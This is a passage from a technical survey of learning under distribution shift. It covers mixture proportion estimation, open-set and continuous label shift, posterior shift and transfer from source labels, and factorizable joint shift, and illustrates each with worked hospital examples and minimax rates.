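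### One known class and an unknown remainder

Suppose the training data contain one lung disease, which causes a shadow on the left lung in half the patients and on the right lung in the other half. In the target hospital, 40% of shadows are on the left and 60% on the right. Some of these patients may have a new disease whose pattern of shadows nobody knows.

Finding the share of patients with the known disease is an example of mixture proportion estimation. The target input distribution F is

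F = kH + (1 − k)G

where H is the distribution of the known class, k is its share, and G is the unknown distribution of everything else. The analyst has samples from F and H but none from G. Subtracting the known part leaves 0.4 − 0.5k on the left and 0.6 − 0.5k on the right. Neither can be negative, so k is at most 0.8, and every value from 0 to 0.8 fits the data exactly.

| Share with the known disease (k) | New disease: left / right | Chance of the known disease, left shadow | Chance of the known disease, right shadow |
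|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% / 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30% / 70% | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0% / 100% | 1 | 0.67 |

A model that always predicts the known disease is wrong for 20% of patients if k = 0.8 and for all of them if k = 0. More scans would only confirm the figures of 40% and 60%.

Even with several known classes, the data alone do not determine the class shares. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this by multiplying every known share by the same number below 1 and counting the removed cases as part of the new class. If two known diseases account for 50% and 30% of patients and a new one for 20%, the same scans also fit shares of 25%, 15% and 60%.

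### Assuming that the largest share is the true one

The largest share that fits is the smallest ratio of the target density to the known class's density, which is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in the example. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, proposed an assumption that makes this the true share. The assumption, now called irreducibility, is that G is not a mixture containing H. Only the last row of the table satisfies it. For example, the 30/70 pattern fails because it is a mixture of 60% known disease and 40% of a disease that affects only the right lung.

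A stronger condition, which is easier to picture, is that an anchor set exists. This is a set of inputs that the known class produces and the remainder never does. If the new disease never causes a left shadow, every left shadow comes from the known disease, so k must be 0.8. The name comes from *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (2016).

Irreducibility can hold without an anchor set. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two normal distributions with different means, where the known class has at least as large a variance as the remainder. Both classes can produce any input, but far enough into one tail almost every case belongs to the known class. Irreducibility fails if the remainder is more spread out. For example, if both means are zero and the remainder has twice the standard deviation,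 its density is always at least half that of the known class. If the known class's true share is 0.5, the largest share that fits the data is 0.75.

Data cannot verify irreducibility. Blanchard, Lee and Scott proved that whenever the target differs from the known class, exactly one way of splitting it satisfies the assumption, so every possible dataset is compatible with irreducibility whether or not it is true. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) notes that anchor sets are even harder to certify, because a finite sample can hardly show that a class has exactly zero probability somewhere. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) instead adopts the largest share as a convention. This gives the estimator a well-defined goal, but a hospital still can't use it to determine how many patients have the new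 disease.

Noisy training labels raise the same problem, because the sample for each class is then a mixture of both classes. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) studied this for neutron detectors, whose laboratory samples always include some gamma rays. They proved that the solution is unique if the two noise rates sum to less than one and neither true class is a mixture containing the other. This solution has the highest total noise rate that fits the data.

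### When irreducibility fails

Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, describe three applications where the assumption is likely to be false:

- Background radiation can cover all the energies emitted by a source such as caesium-137.
- No combination of recorded characteristics makes it certain that a customer will buy a product.
- In health surveys, some people with a condition fail to report it, whatever their other characteristics.

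In all three, the largest share is too high. It equals the true share divided by the highest probability of the known class at any input. If 3% of people buy a product and the type of customer most likely to buy it has a 60% chance of doing so, the largest share is 5%.

This formula also shows what outside knowledge would correct the estimate. Suppose doctors diagnose a sample of target patients with left shadows and find that 62.5% have the known disease. The share in the whole hospital is then 0.625 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.5, with no assumption about what the new disease looks like. Zhu and colleagues extend this to any region where the analyst knows the highest probability of the known class. An upper limit on that probability is also useful, and even one that is too high never makes the estimate more biased than the largest share.

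### What can be learned about the new class

Without irreducibility, the data still give a lower limit on the share of new cases. For any rule that sorts inputs into "known" and "new", Blanchard, Lee and Scott proved that

share of new cases ≥ 1 − (share of target cases called known) / (share of known-class cases called known)

Classifying left shadows as known gives 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2, so at least 20% of the target patients have the new disease. The method also gives a lower confidence limit for finite samples. But no useful upper confidence limit is valid for all distributions, even under irreducibility, unless the input takes only finitely many values. A sample can provide evidence of new cases but can't rule them out, because a new disease may look almost exactly like the known one.

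The same difficulty rules out a rate of convergence that holds for all distributions. Under irreducibility, Blanchard, Lee and Scott's estimator converges to the true share for any pair of distributions, but for every estimator and every sample size, there are distributions for which the average error exceeds a fixed constant.

Convergence can be slow because the estimate may be accurate only where the known class has very few cases. Suppose the known class and the remainder are normally distributed with equal variances, the remainder's mean is half a standard deviation higher, and k is 0.5. Comparing the target with the known class only at inputs below the known class's mean gives an estimate of 0.81 for k. The estimate falls to 0.64 with only inputs more than two standard deviations below that mean, and to 0.55 with only those more than four below, but only 3 in 100,000 known-class cases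 lie in that last region.

In *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, Scott (2015) obtained a rate by adding an assumption about the distributions. Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for their corrected estimator. If some region attains the smallest density ratio exactly, as left shadows do in the example, the error is of order √(log n/n) when both samples have size n.

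Finding the patients most likely to have the new disease is easier than counting them. Dividing the mixture equation by the density of H gives

F/H = k + (1 − k) G/H

For any k below 1, the left side increases with G/H. A classifier trained to separate known-class scans from target scans therefore ranks patients correctly by how typical they are of the new disease. Blanchard, Lee and Scott proved that the best detector for a chosen false alarm rate is the same for every k below 1.

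### Open-set label shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, studied label shift among several known classes when a new class may also appear. For the proportions to be identifiable, they proved, there must be a set of inputs that the new class never produces and on which the known classes remain linearly independent. This is not sufficient, because two such sets can give different answers. Either of two stronger conditions is enough:

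- **Strong positivity:** every known class has its own anchor set, which neither the new class nor any other known class can produce.
- **Separability:** the new class never produces an input that a known class could produce, and the known classes are linearly independent.

With strong positivity, an analyst could estimate the share of each known class separately and assign the rest to the new class, but the errors would add up. Overestimating each of ten known classes by two percentage points would make the new class's estimate 20 points too low. The paper's method, PULSE, first estimates the relative proportions of the known classes and resamples the training data to match them. It then has to solve only one mixture proportion problem.

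Across seven datasets of images, text and biological data, PULSE was 10–25% more accurate on the target than earlier methods for unseen classes. The tests were semi-synthetic, meaning the researchers created the shift themselves. They are weaker evidence of how well PULSE would work on a new disease that closely resembles an old one.

Liu, Liu and colleagues object that many common distributions, including the normal, violate the separability conditions, and that PULSE can then be biased. Their method allows the classes to overlap but assumes that the log density ratio between any two classes is a linear function of chosen features. A mixture of the new class with a known one generally does not have this form, so it cannot be mistaken for the new class. The method also provides confidence intervals for the proportions.

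The uniqueness now comes from the assumed formula, which must hold for a class with no labelled examples. The inputs must also be varied enough. The paper's stated conditions allow an input with only two values, but the method fails for such an input. In the shadow example, k = 0.5 and k = 2/3 both satisfy the formula and fit the data.

### From a sum to an integral

*ReTaSA* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a score for organ failure. Large hospitals receive sicker patients than small clinics, so the distribution of scores differs between them. If patients with the same score have the same distribution of test results everywhere, this is label shift with a numerical outcome.

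The weight on a training example is now a function, ω(y) = p_T(y)/p_S(y), instead of one number per class. Under label shift, the target's joint density is ω(y) times the source's. Integrating over y and dividing by p_S(x) gives

p_T(x)/p_S(x) = ∫ p_S(y|x) ω(y) dy

The inputs determine the left side, and labelled source data determine p_S(y|x). The right side is the average of ω(Y) among source patients with input x.

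Two solutions of this equation differ by a function φ(y) whose average is zero at every input, so the solution is unique if the only such function is zero. This condition is called completeness, and it replaces linear independence. For example, it fails if Y is how far a hormone level is above or below normal and the input reveals only the size of the deviation. If high and low levels are equally common in the source, φ(y) = y has an average of zero at every input. The scans then look the same whether all levels in the target are above normal or half are below.

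Grouping the scores into a few bands gives a finite system again, but it can break the label-shift assumption. If patients in the "severe" band are sicker in the target than in the source, the distribution of test results within that band has changed too.

### Why small errors grow

Completeness guarantees that perfect data give a unique answer, but not that the answer is stable. Suppose the input measures the outcome with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and source outcomes are spread evenly over a wide range. A small wave added to ω(y) also appears in the input density ratio, but measurement error blurs it and reduces its height. A wave that repeats every ten units keeps 82% of its height, one that repeats every two units becomes 139 times smaller, and one that repeats every unit becomes about 370 million times smaller.

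Recovering ω means reversing this blurring, which magnifies errors in the estimated input ratio. An error shaped like a wave of height 0.01 that repeats every two units becomes a wave of height 1.4 in the estimated weights. With finitely many classes, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix limits this magnification, but with a numerical outcome there is no limit because the corresponding singular values approach zero.

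Regularisation prevents the magnification by penalising large shifts. Let ρ = ω − 1, let η be the input density ratio minus 1, and let Tρ be the average of ρ(Y) given the input. ReTaSA minimises

‖Tρ − η‖² + α‖ρ‖²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If blurring multiplies a wave by λ, the penalised estimate recovers a fraction λ²/(λ² + α) of its true height. It magnifies errors by at most 1/(2√α). With α = 0.01, errors grow at most fivefold. The estimate keeps over 98% of the wave that repeats every ten units but only 0.5% of the one that repeats every two.

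The method therefore assumes that little of the true shift is in the fine detail. Kim and colleagues proved that their estimate converges to the truth if the components of the shift shrink quickly enough compared with λ and the densities are smooth. In the example with normal measurement error, this rules out any sudden jump in ω, such as the one created when a hospital admits only patients above a certain score.

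### How slowly the estimates improve

Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues proposed an early method in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013). It reweights the training examples until a kernel-based summary of their inputs matches that of the target inputs. Kim and colleagues point out that neither this method nor a 2016 alternative came with a proof of convergence. They compared all three methods on two real datasets. One task was to predict baseball players' heights from their weights, with outfielders as the target, and the other was to predict temperature from humidity in Szeged, Hungary, with November and December as the target.

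| Source of the weights | Reduction in squared error, heights | Reduction in squared error, temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| True target outcomes | 12.7% | 35.6% |
| ReTaSA | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Kernel matching (2013) | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Distance matching (2016) | −5.9% | −8.4% |

ReTaSA achieved slightly more than half of the possible gain in both cases. The temperature results varied widely from year to year, and the label shift assumption is doubtful for the temperature data because humidity at a given temperature may depend on the season.

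Kim and colleagues' error bound depends on settings that they did not optimise for the sample size. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, derived an explicit rate for a related kernel method that uses n labelled source cases and n unlabelled target cases. A parameter ι measures how smooth the density ratio is in the directions that the inputs reveal. A penalty of strength μ causes a bias of order μ^ι and a sampling error of order 1/(μ√n). Balancing the two gives an error of order

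n^(−ι/(2ι+2))

With ι = 1 this rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With ι = 1/2 it takes 64 times as much, compared with four times for finitely many classes. Smoother ratios allow faster rates, approaching n^(−1/2), but with the quadratic penalty the rate stops improving once ι exceeds 1. Methods that discard the weakest components altogether can keep improving beyond that point.

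Liu and Guo call their rate optimal because it matches the best rate for ordinary kernel regression under a similar condition. A lower bound for this problem would support the claim more strongly. The rate is for error measured in a norm that also accounts for roughness. It also holds for root-mean-square error, but ordinary kernel regression has a faster rate there.

Estimating the weights can take far more data than fitting the final model. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) shows that weighted regression attains the minimax rate when the weights are known, but inaccurate weights leave a bias that more regression data do not remove. For weights estimated from n cases, Liu and Guo's guarantee matches the usual regression rate only if n^(2ι/(2ι+2)) is at least the number of cases used for the regression. With ι = 1 and 1,000 regression cases,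 that means about a million cases for the weights, ignoring constants. Errors in the weights also affect prediction sets, so *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) considers a range of possible shifts instead of a single estimate.

### What more data can achieve

In the shadow example, the range is still 0 to 0.8 with a million scans instead of a thousand. Diagnosing a random sample of target patients would give a direct estimate of the known disease's share, whatever the new disease looks like.

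When the outcome is numerical, more unlabelled scans help if completeness holds and the shift is smooth. If measurement errors average zero, the mean input in the target equals the mean outcome, so the hospital can estimate its patients' average severity at the usual 1/√n rate. Estimating the detailed distribution of severity may take far more data.

If completeness fails, more data may not help with a numerical outcome either, and the regularised estimate can hide the problem. In the hormone example, the inputs look the same whether the target contains only high levels or an equal mix of high and low ones. Even with unlimited data, ReTaSA would estimate that no shift had occurred, because ρ = 0 fits the inputs perfectly and has the smallest penalty.

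## Posterior shift: what old labels are worth when the labelling rule changes

Corrections for label shift work because patients with the same diagnosis have the same distribution of features in the source and the target. A new diagnostic guideline changes which patients receive each diagnosis, so this no longer holds. Collecting more labels made under the old guideline only gives a more precise estimate of the old rule.

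### An error that more source data cannot remove

Linear regression shows the problem most simply. Suppose a hospital predicts recovery time as a weighted sum of ten measurements, and a new treatment changes the coefficients from β to β + δ. If the noise is normal with variance 1, the negative log-likelihood is half the squared error plus a constant. For a patient with measurements X, the old model's prediction is off by δᵀX on average, so its excess risk is

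½ E[(δᵀX)²] = ½ δᵀΣδ

where Σ is the second-moment matrix of the target inputs, which contains the average product of each pair of measurements.

If every coefficient has changed by 0.1 and Σ is the identity matrix, the excess risk is ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05. If the source inputs have the same second moments, a least-squares fit to m labelled source cases has an excess risk of about 0.05 + 5/m, which is 0.055 with 1,000 cases and never falls below 0.05. A fit to n labelled target cases alone has an excess risk of about 5/n, so 100 target labels are as good as any number of source labels.

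The old labels can still help in combination with new ones. Suppose the analyst knows the size of δ but not its direction, and averages the source and target estimates with the best possible weights. The excess risk is then about

5/(n + k), where k = 10/(‖δ‖² + 10/m)

The source data are therefore worth k target labels. In the example, ‖δ‖² is 0.1, so 10,000 source cases are worth 99 target labels, and adding more source cases can never raise this above 100.

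The analyst can estimate Σ from unlabelled target inputs alone, but not δ. Estimating δ requires either target labels or an assumption that links the two labelling rules, although some restrictions on the whole joint distribution can also identify the target from unlabelled data. The WhyShift results suggest that posterior shift is common in tabular data.

### When the best decision stays the same

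Posterior shift can do less harm in classification than in regression, because the best decision depends only on which label is more likely. If a guideline raises the chance of a diagnosis for patients with a shadow from 33% to 45%, and all mistakes count equally, calling them healthy is still the best decision, so a classifier that learned to do this from the old labels doesn't need to change.

In the earlier example, the guideline raised the chance that a patient with the shadow is labelled ill from a third to two-thirds. A classifier trained on old labels still calls these patients healthy, however many labels it has, and is wrong for 19% of all patients. Calling them ill would reduce the error to 10%, so the classifier's excess risk is nine percentage points.

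Cai and Wei rule out such reversals. They assume that the more likely label for each input is the same in the source and the target, and that the two input distributions cover the same region with broadly similar densities. A relative signal exponent, g, then describes how clear the source labels are. If η_S(x) and η_T(x) are the source and target probabilities of label 1, the assumption is

|η_S(x) − ½| ≥ C |η_T(x) − ½|^g

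for some constant C. Take C = 1 and let crowdworkers supply the source labels and experts the target labels. With g = 2, if experts give an image label 1 with probability 0.9, crowdworkers must do so with probability at least 0.66. If the experts' probability is 0.6, the crowdworkers' may be as low as 0.51. With g = ½ it must be at least 0.82, so the source labels are clearer than the target labels on difficult images.

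Suppose the inputs have d dimensions and η_T has smoothness b, at most 1, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the distance between inputs raised to the power b. Cai and Wei proved that the minimax excess risk falls at the rate

[m^((2b+d)/(2gb+d)) + n]^(−b(1+a)/(2b+d))

where a is larger when fewer target cases have nearly even chances of the two labels. Target labels alone give the same formula without the first term, so that term is the number of target labels that the source is worth, up to constants. With b = 1, d = 2 and g = 2, the power is 2/3, and 10,000 source labels count for about 464. With g = 1 they count in full. With g = ½ they count for about 215,000, because each one is more reliable than a target label.

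The power reflects how finely each sample can locate the decision boundary:

1. Consider a patch of inputs of width h near the boundary. The target probability there may differ from ½ by only about h^b.
2. A majority vote is reliable once the number of votes exceeds roughly one over the square of that difference. The patch contains about nh^d target labels, so they can settle patches of width n^(−1/(2b+d)).
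3. Source probabilities may differ from ½ by only h^(gb), so the source can settle patches of width m^(−1/(2gb+d)).
4. Setting the two widths equal gives n = m^((2b+d)/(2gb+d)).

In the example, 10,000 source labels can settle patches about 0.22 wide, the same as 464 target labels.

The excess risk tends to zero as the source sample grows, even without target labels, because under the assumption the source distribution determines the right decision for every input. The rate-optimal method takes a weighted vote among the nearest source cases and the nearest target cases. The right weights depend on b and g, which an analyst rarely knows, so Cai and Wei also give a method that chooses them from the data. It adds neighbours one at a time and stops once the evidence for one label is strong enough. If the source and target neighbours disagree, it chooses the label favoured by the sample with the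 stronger evidence. Not knowing b and g worsens the rate by only a logarithmic factor.

Cai and Wei assume only that the target probability is smooth. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, assume that the source probability is smooth too. The form of the minimax rate then depends on how the two degrees of smoothness compare.

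The shared-decision assumption suits noisy labels of the same fact, such as answers from crowdworkers who do better than guessing. It is doubtful when the definition of the label changes, and label shift often violates it too. In the second hospital, for example, illness became the more likely label for patients with a shadow.

### Comparing rules instead of probabilities

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, compare the performance of whole prediction rules. Let E_S(h) and E_T(h) be the excess risks of a rule h on the source and the target, each measured against the best rule in a chosen class. The transfer exponent ρ is the smallest number for which some constant C satisfies

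C × E_S(h) ≥ E_T(h)^ρ

for every rule in the class. With C = 1 and ρ = 1, a rule within 0.0001 of the best on the source is within 0.0001 of the best on the target. With ρ = 2, the guarantee weakens to 0.01.

The exponent can be large even if P(Y|X) has not changed. Suppose patients are ill if a blood test exceeds an unknown cut-off. The target has plenty of patients on both sides of the cut-off, but in the source the density of patients just above it is proportional to their distance from it. Setting the cut-off 0.1 units too high then mislabels a share of target patients proportional to 0.1, but a share of source patients proportional to 0.1², so ρ is 2. From this target to this source, the exponent is 1. Cai and Wei's exponent, by contrast, describes only how clear the labels are.

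When labels contain little noise, Hanneke and Kpotufe's method has an excess risk of at most the smaller of (v/m)^(1/ρ) and v/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where v is the VC dimension of the class. Noise changes the exponents, and for noisy problems they proved that no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) describes m^(1/ρ) as the effective size of the source sample. With ρ = 2, 10,000 source labels count for about 100. Cai and Wei's figure of 464 is for a different class of problems, so comparing the two numbers does not show which assumption is more favourable.

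An analyst who knew which sample was more informative could discard the other and lose only a constant factor. It is harder to find out which one that is, because comparing the two models on held-out target cases can leave an error of order 1/√n, which may be far larger than the error of the source model. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead keep every rule whose error on the target sample is not clearly worse than the lowest, then choose the one with the lowest source error. This method achieves the better of the two rates without knowing ρ.

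They also consider the case where the best source rule, h*, is wrong for the target. A similar method then has an excess risk of at most the smaller of

- E_T(h*) plus an error that shrinks as the source grows
- an error that shrinks as the target sample grows.

E_T(h*) is the classification counterpart of ½ δᵀΣδ, and in the guideline example it is nine percentage points. The source rule may still be the better choice when there are few target labels, but once there are enough to bring the second bound below nine points, the old labels no longer matter.

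The method thus limits negative transfer, where adding source data makes predictions on the target worse than using target data alone. *Help Me Help You* (2024) also notes that a method that can adapt to how useful the source is avoids negative transfer automatically.

The same theory can guide spending on labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe a procedure that buys source and target labels in rounds, doubling the budget for each in every round, and stops once either sample is enough to certify the required accuracy. The total cost is close to the lowest possible, even though the analyst never estimates how informative the source is. The guarantee requires unlabelled target inputs, and it assumes that a best rule for the source is also best for the target.

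### Using target labels to correct the source model

Even when the best decision has changed, the source data may still rank patients usefully. In *Adaptive transfer learning*, Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021) use a decision tree to divide the inputs into cells, with a separate function in each cell linking the source and target probabilities. The analyst then has to find the source probability in each cell that corresponds to a target probability of one half.

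In the guideline example, any cut-off between the old model's two predictions, 1.4% and 33%, gives the best decisions under the new guideline. If the guideline applied only to patients under 50, the tree would need two cells with different cut-offs. Each extra cell adds a cut-off to learn from scarce target labels. The method calibrates the tree on one part of these labels and keeps an independent part for the final step.

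Maity, Dutta and colleagues proposed a different link in 2024. As Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, explain, it treats the target probability as a linear adjustment of the source probability. On the log-odds scale, for example, the adjustment could be

target log-odds = source log-odds + c₀ + c₁x

In the guideline example, let x = 1 for patients with a shadow and 0 for the rest. Then c₀ = 0, and c₁ = ln 4 because the odds of a diagnosis for patients with a shadow rise from ½ to 2. Label shift between two classes is the special case c₁ = 0.

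The source data determine the complicated part of the relation, which might be a function of a whole image, so the target labels are needed only to estimate a few numbers. If the true change does not have the assumed form, more source labels cannot remove the resulting error.

### Training on old and new labels together

A simpler approach is to pool the two samples and give the source cases less weight. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, analyse this for support vector machines, classifiers that penalise training cases on the wrong side of the decision boundary or too close to it.

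They define a population's local vote at an input as the density of cases there multiplied by P(Y=1|x) − P(Y=0|x). The sign of the vote gives the more likely label. Its size depends on how common the input is and how one-sided its labels are. If the source has a share u of the total training weight, then

combined vote = (1 − u) × target vote + u × source vote

Suppose the target vote is 0.2 and the source vote is −0.3. The combined vote is 0.2 − 0.5u, so it gives the wrong label once u exceeds 0.4. In the guideline example, the votes for patients with a shadow are 0.09 and −0.09, so the label reverses at u = 0.5. If a hospital pools 900 old patients with 100 new ones and weights all patients equally, u is 0.9. In that pool, 37% of patients with a shadow have the diagnosis, so the model classifies them as healthy.

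The reversal point varies between inputs. If the source is three times as dense as the target at some input, and its labels there are equally strong in the opposite direction, the label reverses at u = 0.25. Lowering the weight of the whole source to prevent this also reduces the source's contribution at inputs where the two agree.

Pooling can do harm even if it reverses no labels. Chen and Feng compare two sources, each with the same input distribution as the target and half the total weight when pooled with it. The first source's votes are three times as strong as the target's and in the same direction, so the combined vote is twice the target's. The second source's votes are half as strong and in the opposite direction, so the combined vote is a quarter of the target's. In both cases the best decisions for the pooled data are still right for the target, but a mistake counts twice as much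 on the pooled data as on the target with the first source, and a quarter as much with the second.

Suppose training reduces the excess loss on the pooled data to 0.05. The excess loss on the target is then guaranteed to be at most 0.025 with the first source and at most 0.20 with the second. If target labels alone would guarantee at most 0.10, adding the first source improves the guarantee and adding the second makes it worse. The loss is the hinge loss used by support vector machines, and its excess is never smaller than the excess classification error.

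Chen and Feng computed the best guarantee of this kind for any pair of distributions and any positive weight on the target. Training on the pooled data does not penalise target mistakes at inputs where the source has reversed the label, so the guarantee includes an error from those inputs that stays the same at every sample size. Elsewhere, the most damaging mistakes are at inputs where the source and target votes nearly cancel, because the pooled data barely penalise them.

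### Why the value of the source has a ceiling

Chen and Feng studied flat decision boundaries to find out how much a source can help any method. The inputs are spread evenly over a ball in at least two dimensions. In each population, P(Y=1|x) − P(Y=0|x) equals wᵀx times a positive factor that depends only on the distance from the centre and is the same in both populations, so the boundary is perpendicular to w.

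The target direction has length 1. The source direction has a component of length s along it, called the strength, and a component of length t at right angles to it, called the tilt. With s = ½ and t = 0, the source has the same boundary as the target but weaker labels. With s = 1 and t = 0.1, its boundary is about 5.7 degrees from the target's.

For a fixed dimension, a known positive s and a tilt of at most t, the minimax excess risk is, up to constants,

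1 / [n + ms²/(1 + mt²)]

The second term in the brackets is the number of target labels that the source is worth. With n = 100, m = 10,000, s = 1 and t = 0.1, it is 10,000/101, or about 99. The table gives its value for other source sizes and tilts when s = 1.

| Labelled source cases | No tilt | Tilt of 0.1 | Tilt of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 11 |
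| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 11 |

The source's contribution can be written as s²/(1/m + t²), which separates two kinds of uncertainty. The term 1/m comes from the limited size of the source sample and shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The term t² comes from not knowing how the source and target are related, and source data cannot reduce it. The contribution therefore never exceeds s²/t², which is 100 in the example. The same formula applies to the regression example, with the change of 0.1 in each coefficient replacing the tilt. Chen and Feng note that Fan, Gao and Klusowski had found bounds of the same form for logistic models, assuming a minimum signal strength.

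This ceiling is a failure of identifiability. Suppose the analyst knows the source distribution exactly and its direction points due north. If s = 1 and the tilt is 0.1, the target direction could be 5.7 degrees east or west of north. Both are compatible with the same source distribution, so even infinitely many source labels cannot distinguish them.

The source is still useful because it rules out directions far from north. A sample of n target labels locates the direction with an error of order 1/√n, which is 0.1 when n = 100. With many more than 100 target labels, the target sample determines the direction more precisely than the source can.

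The best weighting also depends on the tilt. With every constant set to 1, Chen and Feng's bound on the excess risk is 0.0100 for the 100 target labels alone and 0.0099 when all 10,100 cases are weighted equally, so simple pooling barely helps. The bound falls to 0.0050 when the 10,000 source cases together have about the same weight as the 100 target cases. With a tilt of 0.2, weighting every case equally raises the bound to 0.039, nearly four times the bound for target labels alone.

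### Checking the source against target labels

The strength and tilt are usually unknown. Chen and Feng's method divides the target labels into four parts. It uses the first to estimate the strength and choose a weight for the source, the second to train a model together with source data, and the third to draw a rough boundary from target labels alone. If the source-assisted model disagrees with the rough boundary outside a narrow band around that boundary, the method instead uses a model trained only on the fourth part.

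Under the flat-boundary model, this method comes within a factor of log(n + m) + 1 of the minimax rate, up to constants, without knowing s or t. If the source is arbitrary, it comes within the same factor of the rate for target labels alone. Source data can still help refine the boundary inside the band, where mistakes raise the error rate only slightly because the two labels are almost equally likely.

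The guarantee is weak at moderate sample sizes. With 100 target and 10,000 source labels, the logarithmic factor is about 10, but a source with a tilt of 0.1 can at best roughly halve the error. The check is also impractical as described, because in two dimensions it needs a grid on the order of 10²⁴ points for samples of this size.

In their simulations, Chen and Feng instead used ordinary cross-validation on the target labels to decide how much weight to give the source. The boundary between the classes followed two spiral arms, and they rotated it in the source. With 50 target and 1,000 source labels, cross-validation gave the source substantial weight at small rotations. At 135 degrees, it chose the target labels alone in all 100 runs of a follow-up experiment. Giving every case equal weight made the model consistently wrong over large areas, while giving the two samples equal total weight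 made its predictions unstable. When the source and target were identical, cross-validation did somewhat worse than full pooling at the largest source sizes.

### Labels that help only when reversed

Source labels can be highly informative even if they are usually the opposite of the target labels, as when one database codes illness as 1 and another codes it as 0. Reversing them would recover the information. But if they are only given a weight that depends on the input alone, any positive weight pulls the combined vote in the wrong direction, so the best weight is zero.

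Weights that also depend on the label can recover some of the information by emphasising the few source cases whose labels match the target. Suppose the right label is "ill" and appears on 75% of target cases but 5% of source cases. Matching the target proportions requires a weight of 15 on source cases labelled "ill" and about 0.26 on the rest. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 10,000 source labels with these weights are equivalent to about 880 equally weighted ones. To choose the weights, the analyst also has to know how the two sets of labels are related, and with that knowledge could simply reverse the labels instead.

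Chen and Feng proved that no choice of nonnegative weights eliminates the loss entirely. Their theorem covers exactly fitted support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, which gives nearby inputs similar scores. In the problems they consider, one label is the best prediction for every target input, and at least 95% of source labels are the opposite label.

There is a small chance that every label in both samples is the wrong one. No weighting can then help, because the data contain no correct label to emphasise, and every such classifier predicts the wrong label everywhere. A rule that takes the majority source label and reverses it is right. The worst-case excess risks satisfy

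- nonnegative weights: at least ½ × (1/4)^n × (19/20)^m
- reversal allowed: at most ⅝ × (19/100)^(m/2)

With five target labels and 20 source labels, the first bound is about 0.00018 and the second is about 0.00000004, so the first is more than 4,000 times the second. This ratio grows exponentially with the size of the source sample, as long as the target sample is at most half that size.

Both risks are tiny here, so the exponential ratio exaggerates the practical loss. The theorem also does not apply to approximate fits or other kinds of classifier. For the classifiers it covers, knowing that the labels are reversed does not remove the loss, because the method still has to train on the labels as they are.

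### Moving the decision boundary

Wang and Ning correct the decision rule itself. A rule's decision region is the set of inputs for which it predicts label 1. They assume that a change of known form, such as a shift or rotation, brings the source's best region to within a small distance of the target's best region. For example, a guideline that lowers a blood-pressure threshold from 140 to 130 shifts the boundary by ten units, even if the threshold also depends on age in a complicated way.

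The method has four steps:

1. Train a support vector machine on the source data to estimate the old decision region.
2. Use half of the target labels to find the shift or rotation of that region that makes the fewest mistakes.
3. Train another support vector machine on the same half of the target labels alone.
4. Use the other half to choose between the moved rule, the original source rule and the target-only rule.

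This link restricts only the boundary, unlike the links between probabilities. The probabilities on either side may change in any way that leaves the more likely label the same. The second step is hard to optimise because the number of mistakes changes in jumps as the boundary moves, but a numerical search is feasible when there are few parameters.

How much the source data help depends on how much of the boundary's shape stays the same. If the boundary is a straight line through the centre in two dimensions and may rotate by any angle, the angle is the only thing to learn, and the source adds nothing. If the boundary is a spiral, the source can supply the whole shape, and the target labels are needed only to estimate the angle. In Chen and Feng's simulation, cross-validation excluded the source when the boundary had rotated by 135 degrees, because no weight made it useful. A method built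 to assume a rotation would have needed to estimate only the angle, but Chen and Feng did not test one.

If the change does not have the assumed form, some error remains in the moved boundary, and Wang and Ning's error bound includes a term for it. The choice in the fourth step limits the damage, but its precision depends on how many labels remain. With 100 target labels, 50 are left for that step. If two rules disagree on 10% of patients, the standard error of the difference between their measured error rates can be as high as 4.5 percentage points, so the comparison can detect severe negative transfer but can easily miss a milder case.

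## Joint shifts: which restrictions make the target recoverable

Unlabelled target inputs are enough to recover the target distribution under covariate shift, and under label shift if the classes' input distributions are linearly independent. But both shifts can happen together, as when a hospital's patients get older in the same year as an outbreak. A model of joint shift has to allow for such cases while restricting the possible shifts enough that only one target distribution fits the inputs.

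### Multiplying the two density ratios

The density ratio depends only on the input under covariate shift and only on the label under label shift. *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022) proposed allowing any product of the two:

P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y) = g(x) b(y)

A label shift followed by a covariate shift has this form. Tasche proves the converse for numerical labels as well as classes. Weighting the source by b gives a label shift, and weighting the result by g gives a covariate shift.

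The assumption does not identify the target. Take any positive function b and set g(x) = [P_T(x)/P_S(x)] / E_S[b(Y)|X=x]. Then

Σ_y P_S(x, y) g(x) b(y) = P_S(x) g(x) E_S[b(Y)|X=x] = P_T(x)

so every b reproduces the target inputs exactly. Only the ratios between the values of b matter, which leaves K − 1 free numbers for K classes.

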